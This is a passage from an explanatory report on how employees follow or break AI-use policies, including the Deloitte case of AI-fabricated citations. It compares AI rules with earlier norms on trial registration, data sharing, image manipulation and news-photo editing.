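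Training also has a misleading correlation with misuse. Employees with AI training reported more inappropriate or careless use than those without it (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But "training" meant any education in AI or a related field, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a course on the employer's rules. Trained employees were also more likely to say that they usually checked AI output and thought about its limitations (53% against 40%). They may simply have been better at recognizing their own misuse.

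In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organization, 65 employees answered a question about AI policy. Forty-one weren't aware of any, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. The study doesn't establish whether a policy existed or whether knowing about it made those six comply. In Deloitte's much larger survey, half of AI users had received no formal guidance or training.

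### When the approved tool isn't good enough

Employers can give staff an approved AI tool instead of only telling them what not to use. In the Melbourne study, 70% of AI users said they used free public tools for work and 42% used tools their employer provided, with some using both. In the May 2026 poll, 52% of employees said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free, publicly available ones, which left many people without an approved tool better than the free public ones.

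Employees may prefer a commercial AI tool even when their employer provides one. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) examines Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with several thousand employees. In January 2024, the laboratory introduced Argo, an internal chatbot that didn't store conversations or share them with outside companies. The researchers surveyed 66 employees, interviewed 22 of them and analyzed eight months of usage records. Use of Argo was small but growing. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the study, workers preferred a commercial tool to the approved internal ones and had inconsistent ideas of what the policy required.

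One possible reason is that Argo ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI already offered the stronger GPT-4 to paying customers. Employees working off site also had to connect through the laboratory's private network. Argonne added GPT-4 Turbo only after the researchers had finished collecting data, so the study can't show whether a better model drew people away from commercial tools. The researchers also recruited their small sample through mailing lists and presentations, which may have attracted people already interested in AI.

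Some employees who avoid the company's AI tools do the work manually instead of turning to a forbidden tool. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, 54% of workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work manually, according to Fortune (2026). WalkMe, which conducted the survey, sells software that helps companies get employees to use new technology. Fortune attributes the avoidance to workers' fear of what happens if AI works too well, rather than to poor tools.

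Blocking outside tools has limits too. Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a staff member who used AI against its rules and got around blocked sites with personal accounts. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Bloomberg, in the article Claims Journal republished, that organizations can't hope to block every AI tool. He recommends talking openly with staff about which tools they want and setting clear limits on their use.

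There appears to be no published experiment in which a firm randomly gave some staff an approved tool and measured whether they used forbidden ones less. A large company could run one by introducing the tool in a random half of its offices first, then comparing how much company data went to personal AI accounts in each half. It would also need an anonymous survey to detect use on personal phones.

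### What managers signal

Employees may learn more about which uses of AI are acceptable from their manager than from a written policy. Controlling for demographics and other workplace practices, Makridis found that US employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Employees who received good feedback and trusted the leadership were more likely to see the strategy as clear. Makridis infers that people judge the strategy by managers' daily behavior rather than by formal announcements.

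Gallup reports a similar gap within organizations that provide AI. Of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported AI use, 78% used it frequently, compared with 44% of other employees. A supportive manager could make employees more willing to use AI, but employees who already use it may also notice the support more. These figures measure how often employees use AI, so they don't show whether employees follow AI policy.

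Gallup surveys the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could follow some of them as they changed employers. Among them, frequent AI use was associated with more burnout when the employer had no clear AI strategy, and a clear strategy offset most of the difference. This is better evidence than a single survey because the same person experiences both workplaces, but a new job changes much more than the AI strategy. The comparison also covers only burnout, and no one seems to have made the same one for rule-breaking.

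On Bicchieri's account of norms, a manager who openly uses approved tools or openly ignores the policy would show staff both what others do and what they accept. Senior people may not set the best example. In the Gallup data, senior leaders are about twice as likely to use AI frequently as employees who don't manage anyone, and in the Melbourne study, higher earners were more likely to break AI policies even after allowing for how often they used AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that such people may feel entitled to decide for themselves how to use it, or have formed their habits before any guidelines existed.

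### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Surveys can't show what happens when a breach reaches a client. One such case is unusually well documented because the client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, released its correspondence under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

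Deloitte dated its final report July 4, 2025. On August 22 a journalist told the department that an academic had found serious errors in the report. It cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article and, according to the journalist, cited that article for a point it didn't make. Paoli (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

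The department had agreed to let Deloitte use specific AI tools to analyze computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations, and later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. Its staff apologized for the mistakes at once, but the department says they never told it that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that staff hadn't followed its policy on telling clients about AI use.

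The client demanded back the final installment of A$97,587 because the report hadn't met professional standards and Deloitte had broken its internal policy. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid the money, about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte's chief risk officer also directed a review of the report, which led to corrected references and a revised summary of the court case. The firm stood by its findings and recommendations.

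Its letter about the corrections says the methodology now records the use of AI on the technical work, which the client had approved in advance. The letter doesn't mention adding a similar statement about the citations, where AI had caused the problems, or changing how staff check citations.

The government also plans to add standard contract clauses that hold consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not they use AI, and require them to be transparent about its use, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that officials told senators in December 2025 that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. Losing that place could cost the firm far more than one installment.

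The clauses would turn a policy like Deloitte's internal disclosure policy into an obligation the client can enforce. But the department learned of these errors only because an outside expert read a published report and recognized that some sources were wrong. Many consulting reports stay private, so a client that wants to catch invented references has to check them itself or pay someone to.

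## How norms and rules formed around earlier technologies

The first rules on chatbots are about four years old, so nobody can yet say how well they will last. Online databases, image-editing software and digital cameras raised similar questions earlier about what professionals could do in private and who would check. Four cases have a long enough record to compare: registering clinical trials, sharing research data, screening papers for altered figures and copied text, and editing news photographs.

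### Registering clinical trials

Companies and researchers have tended to publish the clinical trials that went well, which makes treatments look better than they are. If they have to list each trial in a public registry before it starts, anyone can later see which trials were never published, or whether the researchers changed what they measured.

Medical researchers had called for clinical trial registries since at least 1974, according to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (Turner, 2004). Hundreds existed by 2004, but registration was often voluntary. A 1997 US law required sponsors to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, yet companies had registered only 48% of 127 cancer trials that met its criteria.

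In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden data on antidepressants for children. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which now also advises on AI, announced a new rule in *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004). The committee's 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005, and older trials had until September 13 of that year to register.

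*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the main US registry before and after the September 13 deadline. The number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in less than five months, mostly because of a spike in the weeks around the deadline. The table covers the trials that tested a treatment.

| Who registered the trial | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 | Growth |
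|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1-fold |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3-fold |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 18-fold |

The timing suggests that the editors' rule drove the increase in registrations, although there was no comparison group, and scandals over the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx had already made hidden trials a public issue. Of the trials that companies added between the two dates, 45% were of a kind that the 1997 law didn't require them to register, compared with 4% of the company trials already registered. Universities, whose registrations grew fastest, depend heavily on publishing in good journals.

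The editors also influenced what people wrote in the registry. Some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. In May 2005, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues warned in *Update on Trials Registration* that editors would treat such an entry as inadequate. Merck used vague names in 120 of its 132 records that month, but in only one of 184 by October. Companies were less thorough with the field for a trial's main outcome, which was optional for them. They left it blank in 24% of new records, and Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239 trials.

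The rule probably worked so well because editors controlled access to the journals where researchers most wanted to publish years of work, and complying took only an online form. An editor could check compliance by looking up a registration number and comparing two dates. Eleven journals also acted together, so an author couldn't avoid the rule just by submitting to the next journal on the list.

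New trial registrations worldwide rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013, a fivefold increase relative to the number of trial publications (Viergever 2015). But compliance is still far from complete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered in advance 64% of trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Registration also did not always hold authors to their original plans, even in the ICMJE's own journals. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias of Randomized Controlled Trials* found that, in the first years after the rule, 17% of the trials it examined had substantially changed their main outcome between registration and publication.

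Many journal editors evidently don't check whether trials were registered in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Of these, 155 were eventually published, nearly all in other journals, and 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the articles openly acknowledged the problem.

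*The BMJ* also asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of the 72 who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, since a US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls, but the median delay among the late trials was 193 days. Blanco and colleagues didn't rely on the start dates in the registries, because authors sometimes change them to make a late registration look early. A journal that asks authors about AI use and doesn't check their answers has no reason to expect more accurate ones.

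### A legal duty without fines

A 2007 US law went beyond registration and required sponsors to report results for many trials of drugs and medical devices. The sponsor (the company or institution in charge of the trial) has to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

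Some researchers saw the 2007 law as a model for other countries. Bian and Wu (2010), in *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency*, argued that only a law, not ethical codes or editors' rules, had the power to reach every trial.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* covers all 4,209 trials that DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, including late reports, for 63.8%. The on-time share had stopped improving in mid-2018. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4%. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had imposed any.

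Little has changed since. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* reported in April 2026 that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, shows no fines. The FDA also turned down a petition to start imposing them, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Instead, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026. By its count, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers have no results in the registry (FDA, 2026).

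It would be easy to conclude that a rule without penalties does nothing, but trials outside the law have done much worse.

| Trials past their reporting date | Did the US law apply? | Results in the US registry |
|---|---|---|
| All identifiable covered trials, 2019 | Yes | 64% |
| One class of diabetes drugs | Yes | 89% |
| The same class of drugs | No | 26% |
| Thirty UK universities, 2020 | Almost never | About 10% |

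The diabetes figures come from *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, and the British ones from *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The groups differ in other ways. Covered trials are more often backed by a large company, and a British university may publish in a journal and see no need to also use an American registry. But Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015), in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials*, looked at 243 trials of antibody drugs and found that both publication and online reporting rose after the law passed. The law probably got many sponsors to report even though no fines had been issued.

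Large organizations seem to account for much of this. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors. They were 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. A big drug company has staff whose job is to meet legal deadlines, whether or not anyone enforces them. An AI policy might likewise have more effect in a bank with a compliance department than in a two-person law office.

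### Data "available on request"

Other scientists need the raw data behind a paper to check its results or to reuse the data for something new. Researchers customarily shared data with colleagues who asked. But preparing the files takes work, and a stranger who asks for them may be hoping to find a mistake.

The custom of sharing research data was weak. *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence* covers a request for the data behind 49 psychology papers. Authors shared at least some data for 21 papers and promised data for 12 more that they still hadn't delivered six years later. An explicit journal rule didn't necessarily help. For *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) requested data from ten authors whose journals required sharing. Four refused, and none of them changed their minds when reminded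 of the rule.

Many journals then began to require a data availability statement, in which authors say whether and how others can get the data. Authors could comply by promising to share on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested those promises in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, using papers that 333 journals published in January 2019. They requested data from 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share, and 123 (7%) supplied it. Only 254 authors replied, according to Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, so nearly half of those who replied kept their word. A promise to share on request is of little use if requests go unanswered, even though some of the authors who didn't reply may have changed jobs or taken the message for spam.

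Evidence from surgery is just as discouraging. The ICMJE introduced its own requirement for data-sharing statements in clinical trials, and *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before the policy with 65 from after it. The number of detailed statements rose from none to 11, but the researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. Five of the 11 statements offered data by email, and the researchers couldn't reach any of those five contacts.

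In larger samples, too, authors supplied data-sharing statements more readily than the data. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) found that 334 of 487 trials in three leading journals declared data sharing, but only two had put patient data on a journal's website for anyone to use. Privacy explains some of this gap, because patient data often can't be made public. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers and found that authors increasingly included the required statement, but only about 20% of the statements pointed to a public repository, the method the journal preferred.

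More research data becomes available when journals require authors to deposit it before publication. *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (Vines and colleagues, 2013) looked for one common type of genetic data. At journals that required both a deposit and a statement of where the data were, the odds of finding the data online were almost a thousand times those at journals with no policy. At journals that only recommended a deposit, the odds were barely higher than with no policy. The journals weren't assigned their policies at random, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

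The timing of the check probably explains much of the difference. An editor can open a repository link in a few seconds before publication, while the authors still need the journal to publish their paper. Authors have to keep a promise to share on request only after publication, when the editor no longer has that leverage.

### Altered figures and copied text

Biologists often present results as images, such as photographs of cells or of the dark bands that show which proteins a sample contains. Once image-editing software became common, anyone could erase an unwanted band or paste in a better one. Journals at first relied on authors' honesty and had few written rules about which edits were acceptable.

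*The Journal of Cell Biology* began examining the figures in all accepted papers in 2002. Mike Rossner and Kenneth Yamada set out its standard in *What's in a picture?* (2004). Authors were allowed to adjust the brightness or contrast of a whole image if this hid nothing, but not to add, remove, move or enhance a particular feature. Editors could look for violations by turning up the contrast, which often reveals the edges of a pasted patch. In the following years, the editors had authors remake at least one figure in about a quarter of accepted papers, and withdrew acceptance from about 1%.

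Those numbers show that the check kept bad images out of one journal, but not that it deterred authors, who could send a doctored figure to a journal that didn't check. In *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* (2018), Bucci ran software on a random set of papers and on everything one journal had published, and reported an "alarming level" of manipulation. Some journals now combine screening with a declaration. According to *Passing the test*, *Biology Open* checks figures and has authors certify that they know of every manipulation in them.

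The detection of copied text changed in a similar way. Teachers and editors once had to recognize a stolen passage from memory, and now software compares each essay or manuscript with millions of documents. A match is much better evidence of copying than an AI detector's score is of AI use, because anyone can compare the two passages. An innocent match, such as a quotation or a standard description of a method, is also easy to explain.

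In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to "tortured phrases" in scientific papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence." These seem to come from software that authors used to swap words for synonyms so that copied text would no longer match its source. Other researchers then used the phrases to find more bad papers. Chatbots paraphrase fluently, so they don't leave this trace.

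The best evidence on preventing plagiarism comes from a field experiment, *Rational Ignorance in Education* (2012), in which Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob randomly assigned some American undergraduates to take a short online tutorial about plagiarism. The tutorial substantially reduced plagiarism, above all among the students most likely to commit it. A follow-up survey suggested that it worked by teaching students what plagiarism was, rather than by making them expect to be caught. This suggests that teaching people the rules can matter as well as checks and penalties, though it probably helped that many of these students had been plagiarizing out of ignorance.

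### What a news photographer may change

Long before computers, news photographers lightened and darkened parts of their pictures in the darkroom, and colleagues accepted this as long as the picture still showed what had happened. Digital editing made it easy to go further. Professional codes came to forbid changes that mislead viewers, and editors enforced that norm by dismissing photographers. The *Los Angeles Times* fired Brian Walski in 2003 for merging two of his photographs from Iraq. AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras in 2014 for erasing a colleague's video camera from a picture of a Syrian fighter, even though the camera had no bearing on the story.

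Dismissals show what editors consider unacceptable, but not how many photographers do it. World Press Photo, a leading photojournalism contest, provides a rare measurement of how many do. After a dispute over how its 2013 winner was processed, the contest tightened its rules and began comparing entries in the last rounds with their raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera.

| Contest | Entries disqualified near the final |
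|---|---|
| 2014 | 8% |
| 2015 | 20–22% |
| 2016 | 16% |

The 2014 and 2015 figures come from the contest's statement, quoted in iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* (2015). The lower number for 2015 comes from TIME. The 2016 figure is from TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016).

The share of disqualified entries more than doubled in the second year, even though these photographers knew the rule, knew that experts would examine their files, and stood to lose one of the top prizes in their field. Deterrence theory predicts that very few would take the risk under those conditions. The share fell by four percentage points in 2016, but that is only about seven of the 174 finalists.

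The judges may have become stricter, or photographers may have disagreed with them, and with each other, about where editing becomes manipulation. Gary Knight, who chaired the 2014 jury, called much of the disallowed editing "absolutely unnecessary" and said it had very little effect, according to Imaging Resource's *World Press Photo announces 2014 winner, 8% of finalists disqualified for manipulating* (2014). People rarely risk a major prize for an improvement that nobody would notice, so carelessness or confusion seems more likely than fraud. The next year's chair, Michele McNally, said that digital photography needed "a new and clear set of rules", as Photo Editor's *World Press Photo sets the bar for allowed image adjustments* (2015) reports.

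The contest did not publish the rejected pictures, which made it harder for photographers to learn the rules. Columbia Journalism Review complained in 2015 that photographers were left unsure what was allowed. By contrast, when a court sanctions a lawyer for fake citations, it publishes an opinion describing them, so other lawyers can see what to avoid.

The norm has therefore held best in clear cases, such as erasing a person or an object. Few photojournalists would defend doing that, and an editor can fire someone for it without much argument. The contest even banned a practice that darkroom custom had allowed, darkening an area until its contents disappeared. People still disagree about changes to color, contrast and mood, where there is no obvious point at which a picture stops being faithful.

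### What the successful rules had in common

Trial registration changed behavior fastest, and it had three advantages. Editors controlled publication, which researchers needed; they could easily check compliance; and everyone could agree that compliance meant registering a trial before its first patient enrolled. The other cases each lacked at least one of these advantages. Journals with rules about data also controlled publication, but they usually checked for a statement about the data instead of the data itself. World Press Photo could enforce its rules and check the raw files, but there was no agreed boundary between acceptable and unacceptable editing.

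People also tended to improve whatever gatekeepers checked. Companies registering drug trials replaced vague drug names when editors objected to them, but often left the main outcome blank. Authors wrote data-sharing statements but did not share the data. Plagiarists changed words to avoid matches in detection software. This is a reason to be careful about easy measures of AI compliance, such as the share of manuscripts with a completed AI declaration.

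Four cases can't establish a general law, especially since researchers are more likely to study rules that attracted attention. Two results also don't fit the pattern. The US reporting law seems to have increased reporting without fines, and the plagiarism tutorial worked without making students more afraid of being caught. In both, many people were probably willing to comply once they had a clear duty or understood the rule. The same may be true of the Princeton students who used AI despite a ban but didn't consider it cheating.

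### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI use leaves weaker traces than any of these practices. A registry records when a researcher registered a trial, and a raw file shows what the camera recorded, but a finished essay has no original to compare it with. ICLR tries to create one by requiring reviewers to submit their own first assessment. This is weaker evidence than a raw file, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot for a rough draft as easily as for a polished one.

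Much AI use is also legitimate. Most journals let authors polish their prose with a chatbot, whereas hardly anyone defends hiding a trial as good scientific practice. An AI rule therefore has to separate acceptable help from unacceptable help, and photographers have found this kind of boundary the hardest to agree on. Their experience suggests starting with core violations, such as invented facts and sources, and publishing real examples of borderline cases instead of trying to settle every case in advance.

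Rules for AI also came faster. Thirty-one years passed between the early calls for trial registries and the editors' deadline, while publishers agreed on AI authorship and disclosure within about a year of ChatGPT's release. But they had to write rules for tools that were still changing, and many people had already formed their own habits. AP first barred chatbot text from its stories, then allowed AI summaries three years later. By contrast, the rule against photographers merging two pictures was already in place in 2003 and has not changed.

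Fabricated legal citations are the part of the AI problem most like trial registration, because courts have power over lawyers, anyone can look up a case, and nobody defends inventing one. Yet reports of fabricated citations keep rising. One difference is that medical editors could refuse to consider an unregistered trial, while most courts accept a brief first and learn about a fake case later, if the judge or the other side looks it up. In *The BMJ*'s case, 60 of 72 authors gave the wrong answer about registration. If lawyers are as unreliable, their signed statements are no substitute for a check at filing.

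Journals also face a difficulty that courts don't, because an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal, while a lawyer can't take a rejected brief to a more lenient court. The trials in Blanco and colleagues' study that were later published took a median of 12 months from their submission to *The BMJ*, so rejection often did little more than delay publication. An author whose paper is rejected for undisclosed AI use can also try elsewhere, unless other journals apply the same rule and check for violations.
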